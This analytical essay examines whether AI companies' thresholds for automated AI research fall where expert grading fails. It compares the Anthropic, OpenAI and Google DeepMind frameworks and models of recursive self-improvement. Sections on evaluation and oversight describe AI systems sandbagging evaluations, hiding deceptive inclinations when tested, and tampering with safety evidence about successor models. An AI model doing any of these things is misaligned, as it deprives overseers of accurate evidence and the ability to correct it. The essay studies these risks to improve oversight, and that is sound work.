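# Does the threshold for automated AI research coincide with the limit of expert judgment?

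## The argument and the terms it rests on

AI research automation means using AI systems to do AI research and development (AI R&D), which includes choosing ideas, designing and running experiments, writing code and analysing results. The companies that train the most capable AI systems openly pursue it, and several also list it among the developments that would call for much stronger safeguards. To tell when AI systems have reached that point, someone has to judge how good they are at AI research, and AI researchers are the obvious choice.

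According to the coincidence argument, AI becomes dangerous when it reaches the ability of the best human researchers, which is also when human researchers can no longer tell good work from bad. The argument concerns the near future. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote that AI models could not yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but that they could soon become capable of it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

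### Thresholds, research and grading

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, named in advance, at which a developer says it needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic published its first set in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the policy institute GovAI, the company paired each level with required protections and promised to pause if it could not put them in place before reaching the next level. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later drew on frameworks of this kind. Anthropic has since kept the thresholds but loosened the promise. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry, and does not commit the company to following the recommendations unilaterally.

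In cybersecurity, for example, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra had reached the threshold the company labels Critical. Given suitable tools and access, the model can find previously unknown security holes and work out how to use them to attack a wide range of hardened systems, without human direction. OpenAI said that a model at this level needs stronger safeguards.

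Developers mostly use thresholds to argue that a model has not reached them yet. A rule-out is a confident finding that a model is below a threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and began to ask for an affirmative argument that each model was far enough below the threshold. It admitted at the time that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine precisely how far that was.

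*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages. First, researchers come up with ideas and decide which to pursue. They might ask whether a new technique could improve performance, or why a model behaves as it does. They then design experiments, which mostly means writing and debugging code and gathering data. Next, they run the experiments. This can be as simple as starting a program, but a large training run uses many machines and needs people to notice problems and intervene while it runs. Finally, they analyse the results, which lead to the next ideas. The work includes safety research as well as research that makes systems more capable.

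A company can automate all this gradually, from asking a chatbot for hypotheses to deploying teams of artificial researchers. As it does so, Chan and colleagues expect people to spend less time doing research and more time verifying that the AI systems designed and ran their experiments correctly.

Grading means judging how good a piece of research is, as scientific peer reviewers do, including whether it is correct, whether it matters and whether it has a hidden flaw. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that grades machine-written papers. When its developers compared it with people, it agreed with human assessments about as well as human reviewers had agreed with one another in a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agreement with people is a sensible measure as long as the people are right, but it cannot show that a reviewer, human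 or AI, is right about work that people misjudge.

Some research is also much easier to grade than other research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith treats the difficulty of evaluation as a possible barrier to handing alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended) over to AI. Anyone with the hardware can test whether a new method trains a model in half the time, but there is no such simple test for an explanation of why a model is trustworthy. The limit of expert judgment is the level of work above which the best available human experts, unaided, can no longer grade reliably. Experts with good tools might be able to grade work above that level.

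### The four premises

The coincidence argument rests on four claims:

1. The threshold for automated AI research sits at parity with top human researchers.
2. The serious danger begins at that level.
3. At that level, human experts can no longer grade the work.
4. No earlier sign gives adequate warning.

Matching human researchers is a natural threshold for automated AI research. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, describes the point at which AI systems can do the work of today's AI researchers as a possible critical milestone, because such a system could improve the development of its own successor. A parity threshold is defined by AI matching or replacing human researchers. A developer can instead set an acceleration threshold, defined by how much faster AI progresses, regardless of who does the work. Anthropic's current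 text has a clause of each type.

The claim about danger is the oldest part of the argument. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) takes up his idea and describes one danger, that AI capabilities might improve faster than safety research, faster than a company can deliberate and faster than society can understand and respond. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the podcast makers 80,000 Hours say that each new model arrives sooner than the last, which leaves less time to verify that it is safe before it starts helping to build the next one. Reaching parity would not make an explosion certain. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also allows for cases in which AI systems improve AI systems but the gains quickly fizzle out.

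Chan and colleagues suggest two reasons why experts might lose the ability to grade automated research. The results might be harder for people to understand, for instance because they use novel mathematics, and the errors might be harder to spot. Whether experts lose this ability when the research reaches their own level is an empirical question.

Anthropic itself has given some reasons for pessimism about warning signs. In a filing for its stock-market listing, the company acknowledged that it had not always noticed significant acceleration in its model development immediately and might fail to notice it in time in future, according to UA.News in *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), adds that the company's best task-based tests of AI research ability have saturated, meaning that models score too close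 to the top for the tests to distinguish them. But Anthropic also notes in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with milder safeguards, and if these thresholds work, the fourth premise is false.

If all four claims hold, a developer that waits for its threshold gets no usable signal before the danger begins, and it cannot trust its experts to confirm that a model has reached the threshold. It also cannot trust them to conclude that a model near the threshold falls short, because they may have failed to recognize how good the model's work is. The only prudent course is then to act well before the threshold, on weaker evidence than anyone would like.

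The claims do different jobs, so the argument does not simply collapse when one of them fails. The coincidence itself needs only the claims about danger and about grading. The claim about where companies draw the line turns it into a criticism of their frameworks. If a company puts its line somewhere else, that criticism falls, though danger and the loss of grading may still arrive together. OpenAI, for example, proposes in *People must remain in control of the future* to base shared thresholds partly on perplexity, a statistical measure of how well a model predicts text. Nobody needs to be a brilliant researcher to compute it. (Whether it reveals much about research ability is another matter.)

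If danger begins below parity, experts can still grade the first dangerous systems, so the coincidence does not hold. A threshold set at parity would then come too late. If danger begins above parity, the threshold provides advance warning, but experts can no longer judge systems reliably by the time they become dangerous.

If experts can grade work at their own level, a developer can confirm that a model has crossed the threshold. How reassuring that is depends on how far above their own level experts can grade, since models will keep improving after they match experts. If there is a good earlier sign, developers can prepare even if models become dangerous at exactly the point where experts can no longer grade their work. It would then be wrong to conclude that developers must be caught unprepared.

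### Three points on one scale

It helps to place all this on a single scale of AI research ability, running from weak systems to ones far beyond any human. Three points on it matter:

- **D** is where the serious danger begins.
- **G** is the limit of expert judgment.
- **W** is the first reliable warning that D is coming.

The coincidence argument is that D and G fall at the same place and that W does not come early enough. Other orders are possible and call for different responses.

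| Order on the scale | What developers face |
|---|---|
| W well before D, D before G | They have time to prepare, and experts can still check the work when the danger begins. |
| W well before D, D and G together | Grading fails as the danger begins, but developers have had time to build other checks. |
| W barely before D or not at all, D and G together | The coincidence argument is right. |
| D before W, W before G | The danger begins unnoticed, though experts can still recognise it once they look. |
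| W well before D, G before D | Experts lose their grip while the danger is still ahead, and developers have to steer by signs that need no expert grading. |
| G before D, no adequate W | Experts lose their grip first, and nothing else announces the danger. |

Read literally, the third premise allows the bottom row. If experts lose the ability to grade at some point below parity, they certainly cannot grade at parity. So a person could be wrong that the threshold coincides with the limit of expert judgment and be even more right to worry.

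Whether a warning comes "early enough" depends on its lead time, the interval between the warning and the event it warns of. The scale measures ability, not time, so lead time depends on how fast systems climb it. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year before, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. At double speed, systems cross a gap between W and D in six months that once took them a year. A warning sign that people chose when progress was slower can therefore come too late.

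A company's threshold need not sit at D. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR treats Anthropic's threshold as an early warning. METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July 2026 models had already crossed that threshold, and agrees with Anthropic that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. If METR is right on both counts, this is a real case of W coming before D.

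People also disagreed in this case about whether the warning had come, since Anthropic had concluded in August that its models were below the threshold. In November the company declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Outsiders can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of the redacted material was open to several interpretations. A warning has to be reliable to count as W, and only a few people can judge whether this one was.

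The single scale is a substantial simplification. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that AI systems in some situations predict better than human experts which research ideas will work out, while OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. A system can therefore pass G for one kind of work while remaining below parity in another. G can also move. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who hand over the practical work may lose the detailed knowledge of their systems that they need to find errors, in which case automation would lower the limit of expert judgment. D, G and W are better thought of as ranges than as points, though their order still matters.

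### The comparison with weapons thresholds

Anthropic's policy contains two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and the difference between them does a lot to make the coincidence argument plausible.

One threshold concerns non-novel weapons. Anthropic sets it at AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Grading a model against this threshold is relatively easy for a specialist because she already knows the right answers. She has to decide whether the model's help would get a novice past the places where novices get stuck. She knows so much more than the novice that a model could improve well beyond the threshold before it exceeded her expertise.

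For novel weapons, by contrast, Anthropic's threshold is whether a model could let a well-funded team do work that would otherwise require a world-leading specialist. Anthropic estimates that there are hundreds of such specialists. Only they are qualified to judge whether the model can replace them, and they would have to do so without known correct answers to check its designs against.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) draws a similar contrast between amateur attackers and state ones. Evaluators can probably outperform amateurs, so they can find what an amateur would get out of a model. They might not match a state programme's specialists, whose best abilities are secret.

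Automated AI research looks like the novel-weapons case because one way for a model to meet Anthropic's threshold is to be able to replace the company's entire research staff, who are also the natural people to grade it. But AI researchers can often just run the experiment, whereas no evaluator can responsibly build a new weapon to find out whether the design works. Researchers on the staff also vary widely in ability, so the best of them may still be more capable than a model that equals a typical member. The comparison therefore gives a reason to expect G to fall near D, but doesn't show that it does.

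### Why the order matters

Evaluators test both what an AI system can do and what it is inclined to do. People who study evaluation commonly consider the tests of ability more dependable, because the two kinds of test differ in how a system could spoil them.

A model that can tell when it is being tested can hide a willingness to deceive its users by giving whatever answer looks best, and nothing in the test makes this difficult. Hiding an ability is far harder, because evaluators can train the model on the task and reward success. The model would then have to keep failing while the training strengthened whatever behavior succeeds. Developers can therefore be more confident in claiming that a model can't do something than in claiming that it wouldn't.

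Anthropic's recommendations on sabotage by AI systems follow this pattern. While the risk is only plausible, the company expects that a safety case can be fairly simple and rely heavily on the limits of what models can do. Once the risk becomes harder to rule out, the case will probably also need monitoring, restrictions on what models can access, and evidence that they are not inclined to deceive or sabotage.

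But evaluators can reward success only if they can recognise it. They can keep training and scoring systems past the limit of expert judgment if a measurement settles whether a piece of research worked, but not if only an expert's opinion can settle it. In that case, they can no longer justifiably say that a system can't do the research. If G lies above D, they still have dependable tests of ability when the first dangerous systems appear. If G lies at or below D, they have to fall back on tests of inclination for the systems most able to fool them.

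Anthropic expects this sort of problem at its threshold for automated research. It warns that by then AI systems might be doing much of the research and analysis behind the risk assessment, and might be good at deception and obscuring evidence. It asks developers at that stage to consider carefully whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence. The experts would then have to evaluate the safety case as well as the research, with the same limits on their judgment.

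## Where companies set their thresholds for automated AI research

The first premise of the coincidence argument is that the threshold for automated AI research sits at parity with top human researchers. Companies' frameworks show that this is true of only some thresholds. Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have one at about the level of a top research team. OpenAI has one well below that level and another above it. Several thresholds are defined only by how fast AI is progressing, without reference to human researchers.

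### Anthropic's two thresholds of 2025

Anthropic's original 2023 policy had a threshold for AI systems that could replicate themselves and adapt without human help, but none for AI research. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024. It was worried that AI systems able to significantly advance AI development could bring rapid, unpredictable progress, faster than the company could evaluate the new risks. It also thought such systems might be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields.

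Anthropic split this threshold in two in March 2025, according to the log of policy updates on its website (Anthropic, 2026). A model would reach the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. It would reach the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", a measure of progress that counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power.

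Anthropic quantified "dramatically" using past growth. It estimated that effective scale grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Two years at that rate give 35 × 35, or 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. So a model would reach AI R&D-5 if effective scale grew about 1,000-fold in one year.

AI R&D-4 is set at the level of a beginner and AI R&D-5 is not defined by human ability, so neither threshold is set at parity with top researchers. Experienced researchers judge beginners whenever they hire or supervise them, and would presumably have no trouble applying AI R&D-4.

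In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, but admitted that this threshold was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that it had to rely on more subjective assessments than it would like. This was probably because nobody has tests for much of what a job involves, so someone has to form an opinion about those parts. The model's work is very unlikely to have been too advanced for Anthropic's researchers to follow. If that is the reason, setting a threshold below the experts' own level doesn't guarantee that they can apply it.

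Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the entire policy. The July 2026 version has no entry-level threshold, but it has one for replacing the company's whole research staff. So for Anthropic, the first premise is closer to the truth now than it was in 2025.

### Anthropic's threshold of July 2026

Anthropic's July 2026 threshold covers AI systems that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. Anthropic gives energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself as examples. For now it evaluates only AI research, partly because it finds ability there easier to assess than in the other fields. AI research could also make all the other threats arrive sooner.

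One of the two ways a model can meet the threshold is by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The threshold therefore depends on cost as well as ability, and a model could meet it by becoming cheaper to run, without getting any better at research.

This clause is the closest Anthropic comes to the first premise, because replacing the entire staff includes replacing its strongest members. The clause is also hypothetical, since Anthropic isn't going to remove its researchers to test it. Whether it is satisfied is therefore a matter of judgment, mostly that of the researchers themselves.

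The other way to meet the threshold is for AI progress to double in speed, for reasons that probably have to do with the automation of AI research. Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective scale then grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold in one year and 9 × 9 = 81-fold in two. Doubling the rate of progress means achieving that 81-fold growth in one year, not 18-fold growth. More generally, if effective scale grows by a factor of *f* in a normal year, then at *k* times the normal rate it grows by *f* to the power *k*.

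Anthropic adds that this is different from doubling researchers' productivity, because doubling research inputs doesn't necessarily double output. Its figures imply that the difference can be large. If AI doubled the rate of algorithmic progress without affecting the supply of computing power, algorithms would become nine times as efficient in a year while computing power still tripled. Effective scale would then grow 27-fold, far short of 81-fold. Reaching 81-fold growth this way would require algorithms to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of normal algorithmic progress in one.

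Doubling researchers' productivity may not even double algorithmic progress, because researchers spend part of their time waiting for experiments to finish. If experiments take half of a project's time and AI doubles the speed of everything else, the project takes three quarters as long, so research goes only about a third faster. Researchers could truthfully report that AI has made them twice as productive at their own work while their company was still far from this threshold.

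Anthropic attaches further conditions. Progress must be twice as fast as the company would expect without significant AI contributions, and also twice as fast as the best rate it has seen sustained without them over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, caused much of the doubling. The trend must also look likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it expects the doubling but hasn't yet observed it.

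Anthropic has rewritten this clause twice since February 2026. It first described the threshold as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. Readers pointed out that "progress" could mean either AI capabilities or researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic specified that it meant capabilities.

In July Anthropic considered a harder case, in which AI progress would have slowed to half its old speed, perhaps because new ideas were harder to find, but AI tools brought it back up to the old speed. AI would have doubled the rate of progress relative to what it would have been without those tools, but the company would be moving no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't meet the threshold, because whatever was slowing progress might continue to cancel out AI's contribution. It said it wanted the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement,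 in which AI systems build better AI systems that do the same in turn, and conceded that this had been difficult to define operationally.

As the July case shows, an acceleration threshold doesn't correspond to any fixed level of research ability. A very capable system might fail to double progress if computing power is scarce, while a weaker one might double it if it is cheap enough to run in enormous numbers. The threshold could therefore lie above or below parity, and it could move from year to year without any change in its wording.

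### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains two thresholds for what the company calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. This is a modest human comparison because the model is assumed to help researchers rather than replace them, and the imagined assistant is a capable engineer, not a leading scientist.

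OpenAI treats High as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to speed up. By that point, it wants to have made significant progress on the safety research and security it will need for the Critical level. At High, it specifically requires only security controls. In cybersecurity, by contrast, a model at the High level also needs safeguards against its possible misalignment before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale.

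A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can fully automate AI research, which can be shown in either of two ways. The leading indicator, or early sign, is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is the step from its model o1 to o3 shortened to four weeks, which implies that the original step took about twenty.

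OpenAI's threshold of five times the normal rate is much higher than Anthropic's threshold of twice the normal rate. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings 9-fold growth, so a year at double speed brings 81-fold growth and a year at five times the speed brings about 59,000-fold growth (9 to the fifth power). But the two companies measure from different starting points, and OpenAI always compares with 2024. If ordinary progress has sped up since then for other reasons, such as greater spending on computing power, five times the 2024 rate is less than five times the current normal rate.

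OpenAI's leading indicator, a superhuman scientist, is the only human comparison in these frameworks set above human parity. If experts can no longer grade research once AI matches them, they will have lost that ability before a model reaches this level, and this would be the indicator they were least able to recognise. The lagging indicator is easier to recognise, because people can notice that a better generation of models has arrived without understanding every idea behind it. But nobody can say that a model has crossed that threshold until extreme acceleration has lasted several months.

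OpenAI commits to halting further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, notes that the company had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be.

The wording may soon change. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, links the decision to Astra, which had come close to the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI was still applying the 2025 framework two weeks later, when it concluded that Astra had reached that level.

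Some future policies may not take the form of thresholds. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published at the end of September, argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence about the risks. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice. A separate document from May 2026 explains how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, but OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach.

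### Google DeepMind and two outside proposals

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in its September 2025 version, also sets two thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use in AI development has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level when it could fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

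"Any team" includes the best one, so to reach the automation level a system must match the top of the profession but need not exceed it. Google DeepMind's cost condition is stricter than Anthropic's factor of five. A system that did the work of Google's best team at four times the price would fail Google DeepMind's condition, but one with the same price ratio could still meet Anthropic's.

Outside the companies, the workshop paper *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends a minimum set of safeguards for when AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development. The research organisation Forethought has proposed a threshold of threefold acceleration, between Anthropic's twofold and OpenAI's fivefold.

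The companies' thresholds compare as follows.

| Whose threshold | Human comparison point | Parity or acceleration | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 (2025) | Entry-level researcher | Parity | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-5 (2025) | None | Acceleration, 2× | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic, July 2026, replacement clause | The company's entire research staff | Parity | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
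| Anthropic, July 2026, progress clause | None | Acceleration, 2× | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, High | Mid-career research engineer, as an assistant | Parity, at a middle rank | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal group |
| OpenAI, Critical, leading indicator | Superhuman research scientist | Above parity | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal group |
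| OpenAI, Critical, lagging indicator | None | Acceleration, 5× | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal group |
| Google DeepMind, automation level | Any team of Google's AI researchers | Parity | Google DeepMind |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration level | None | Acceleration | Google DeepMind |

Of these thresholds, only Anthropic's replacement clause and Google DeepMind's automation level fit the first premise. Both companies would also act on acceleration alone if it came first. OpenAI has a lower threshold as well as an acceleration clause. So none of the three companies relies solely on noticing that a model has caught up with the best human researchers, and the coincidence argument is too sweeping as a criticism of their frameworks.

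The frameworks may still fail. A company with an acceleration threshold doesn't have to decide whether a model is as good as its top scientists, but it must measure progress and work out how much of the speed-up AI caused. If it waits to observe the acceleration, it learns of the problem only after AI has started to speed up its own development.

### The case against OpenAI's Critical level

The most direct criticism of any of these thresholds is a post titled *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*. The critic objects that the Critical level triggers too late, that nobody can measure whether a model has reached it, and that OpenAI certifies its own compliance.

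The complaint about lateness concerns OpenAI's lagging indicator. After seven months at five times the 2024 rate, OpenAI would have seen progress that would take almost three years at the 2024 pace. The critic gets about the same figure and points out that Anthropic chose a factor of two.

This is a strong objection to the lagging indicator, but the framework doesn't rely on that indicator alone. OpenAI would also act on a superhuman research agent, without waiting for several months of acceleration. It says it will begin work on safeguards when a system appears likely to cross a threshold, even before any formal decision, and the High level is supposed to prompt preparations earlier still. How much these provisions help depends on whether OpenAI would recognise the early signs. If it couldn't tell that an agent was superhuman, it would have to rely on the lagging indicator, and the objection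 would stand.

The critic notes that OpenAI doesn't define a "generational improvement", explain how to decide when progress in different years is equivalent, or say how long "several months" is. OpenAI gives o1 and o3 as an example, but that isn't enough to judge whether a later pair of models is as far apart. The company evidently thought in 2025 that it could measure self-improvement, since measurability is one of its criteria for tracking a category of risk. Still, the critic seems to be right about measurement. Anthropic has a more detailed definition, has revised it repeatedly, and still admits to difficulty.

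The third complaint is that, in the published safety documentation for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category with no external evaluators. Under the framework, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results and decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Top management can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI brings in outside evaluators when it thinks a model warrants deeper testing and suitable evaluators are available.

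OpenAI plans to build an automated AI researcher, according to its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. It therefore has an interest in whether it is found to have crossed the Critical level, since that finding could oblige it to stop. OpenAI says that fully autonomous self-improvement isn't happening yet and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

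The critic also objects to what the post calls a built-in escape hatch. OpenAI does reserve the right to adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protections. It would have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that overall risk did not meaningfully increase, and stay more protective than that developer. OpenAI would also judge whether it had met these conditions.

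The critic proposes instead that OpenAI halt when a model's time horizon, as measured by METR, passes two months, and that an independent body do the evaluation. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured in working time for a skilled person. This threshold doesn't require deciding whether anything is superhuman or what a generation is, and it takes the decision away from the company. But an evaluator would need many tasks that take skilled people two months, and reliable ways to score them, and such tasks are expensive to produce.

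The discussion under the post, which also appears as *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, raises the opposite worry, that even this would be too lenient and developers should stop now. The reply is that a pause now would be ideal, but a future line will be easier for people to accept politically than one that applies today. This is a reason to choose a line that companies haven't crossed yet, but it doesn't show whether two months is early enough.

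### Who decides, and on what evidence

Anthropic also makes its own decisions. Its internal experts draft the risk assessment. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy, make the final decision and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has powers to oversee the company.

The policy provides for outside review by people who have no financial interest in Anthropic and who see the risk report with almost nothing removed. But Anthropic requires this review only if it has concluded that a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and has removed important information from the public version of the report. The Trust can ask for a review at other times, and Anthropic can choose to arrange one.

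This arrangement is weakest against the kind of error the coincidence argument predicts. If Anthropic's experts underestimate a model's work and wrongly conclude that it falls short of the threshold, no outside review is required. At least 200 employees must receive the complete report and can raise concerns, which helps guard against carelessness or dishonesty but is less useful against an error that all the experts share.

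The evidence could also mislead the people who decide. Anthropic warns that by the time a model reaches the threshold, AI systems may be doing much of the analysis behind risk assessments, and may have tampered with "much of the key evidence". Even an expert who can grade a piece of research could then reach the wrong verdict, because an AI system had selected the results she saw or written the analysis she relied on.

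The warning appears among Anthropic's non-binding recommendations to the industry. Anthropic itself plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for problems, including worrying behaviour by AI systems. People probably could not check so much activity without AI, but the company would be relying on some AI systems to check whether others were trustworthy.

Anthropic thinks the problem could begin before AI can replace its researchers. It has a separate threshold for AI systems that have extensive access and a moderate ability to act on their own and conceal what they are doing. In the near term, it expects this threshold to apply mainly to systems used heavily inside AI companies. Such systems could tamper with the training of their successors, or with the evidence about whether those successors are safe, even if they were far worse at research than the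 best humans.

OpenAI addresses a related danger it calls sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in an evaluation than it would in real use. It proposes either finding a testing method that overcomes the problem or assuming a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

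## Whether the danger begins at parity with top researchers

The second premise is that the serious danger from automated AI research begins when AI systems match the best human researchers. People who worry about it have at least three dangers in mind. AI progress might outpace safeguards and institutions. AI systems might tamper with their successors, or with the evidence about whether those successors are safe. Faster research might also produce other dangerous abilities, such as hacking, before anyone has prepared for them. Only the first danger has much to do with whether AI matches top researchers, and even that connection is weak.

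### How better AI speeds up AI research

Progress in AI comes partly from more computing power and partly from better software, meaning the algorithms and methods companies use to train and run models. When AI systems do some of the research, better software produces better AI systems, which get more research done and so improve the software again. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this the core feedback loop. AI has long had mild feedback of this kind. They ask whether this feedback could become strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating without more people or chips, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration.

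In the simplest case, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and doubling the quality of the software doubles the research those chips can do. Progress then keeps accelerating only if each doubling of research effort yields more than one doubling of software quality. If it yields 1.2 doublings, each doubling of quality takes less time than the last. If it yields only 0.8, each takes longer, and progress slows even though AI is doing all the work.

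Diminishing returns make this condition hard to meet. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so the next one takes more effort. Cunningham and colleagues point out that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort.

Limited computing power also slows progress. AI researchers test ideas by running experiments, and a million artificial researchers would still have to share the company's existing chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, and final training runs took the other 10%. Some better algorithms also help only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues model an extreme case in which AI keeps discovering such algorithms but models stop improving, because the company lacks the chips to use them.

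Each round of the loop also takes time. Training a large model takes three months or more, according to Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026). *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows mathematically that growth can't approach infinity within a finite time unless the time per round rapidly approaches zero. Even if the time per round doesn't shrink that way, progress could still be faster than exponential.

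### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated how close AI companies are to a self-sustaining acceleration. They assume that research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have each tripled every year, so each doubling of effort has brought one doubling of efficiency. If AI did all the research in the way described above, this ratio would be exactly the borderline for self-sustaining acceleration. Since AI doesn't, the calculation also depends on how much additional research a company gets from a more capable model.

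They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score from the research organisation Epoch AI. Their figures imply that doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, a 4.5-point gain must double research effort, so each point must raise it by roughly 15%.

The gain seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling the efficiency of algorithms would increase research effort by about half. They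 conclude that progress isn't yet self-sustaining, though the gain per point is probably rising and could reach the required level in the near future.

This conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of how fast algorithms improve. The same paper lists another estimate, that algorithms have become ten times as efficient each year. If that is right and the other assumptions stay the same, the required gain falls to about 7% per point, and a genuine fourfold increase in productivity would be enough. The companies could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems.

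Other estimates differ widely. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* argues that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that self-sustaining acceleration requires AI to improve fast enough both at taking over new research tasks and at doing more work with the same computing power. Fast progress on one can't make up for slow progress on the other. Progress on new tasks is probably fast enough, but progress on efficiency is borderline. The acceleration sustains itself in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations.

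Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. In their simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors leads to a singularity, meaning growth that approaches infinity, within six years. This result depends on the forces that slow growth staying weak for years, but it shows that modest automation outside AI companies can matter.

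In the model Cunningham and colleagues use, full automation isn't enough for a self-sustaining acceleration if returns diminish too quickly or the company runs short of chips. It isn't strictly necessary either, because the condition for acceleration depends on how much research each improvement adds, and AI could meet it while people were still doing some of the work.

### Why parity still matters for speed

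Parity matters because any work that only people can do limits how fast research can go. If researchers have to do half of the work themselves, a company's research can't go more than twice as fast, even if AI does the other half instantly. If they have to do a tenth, the limit is ten times. The limit disappears only when AI can do every part of the job, including deciding which experiments are worth running.

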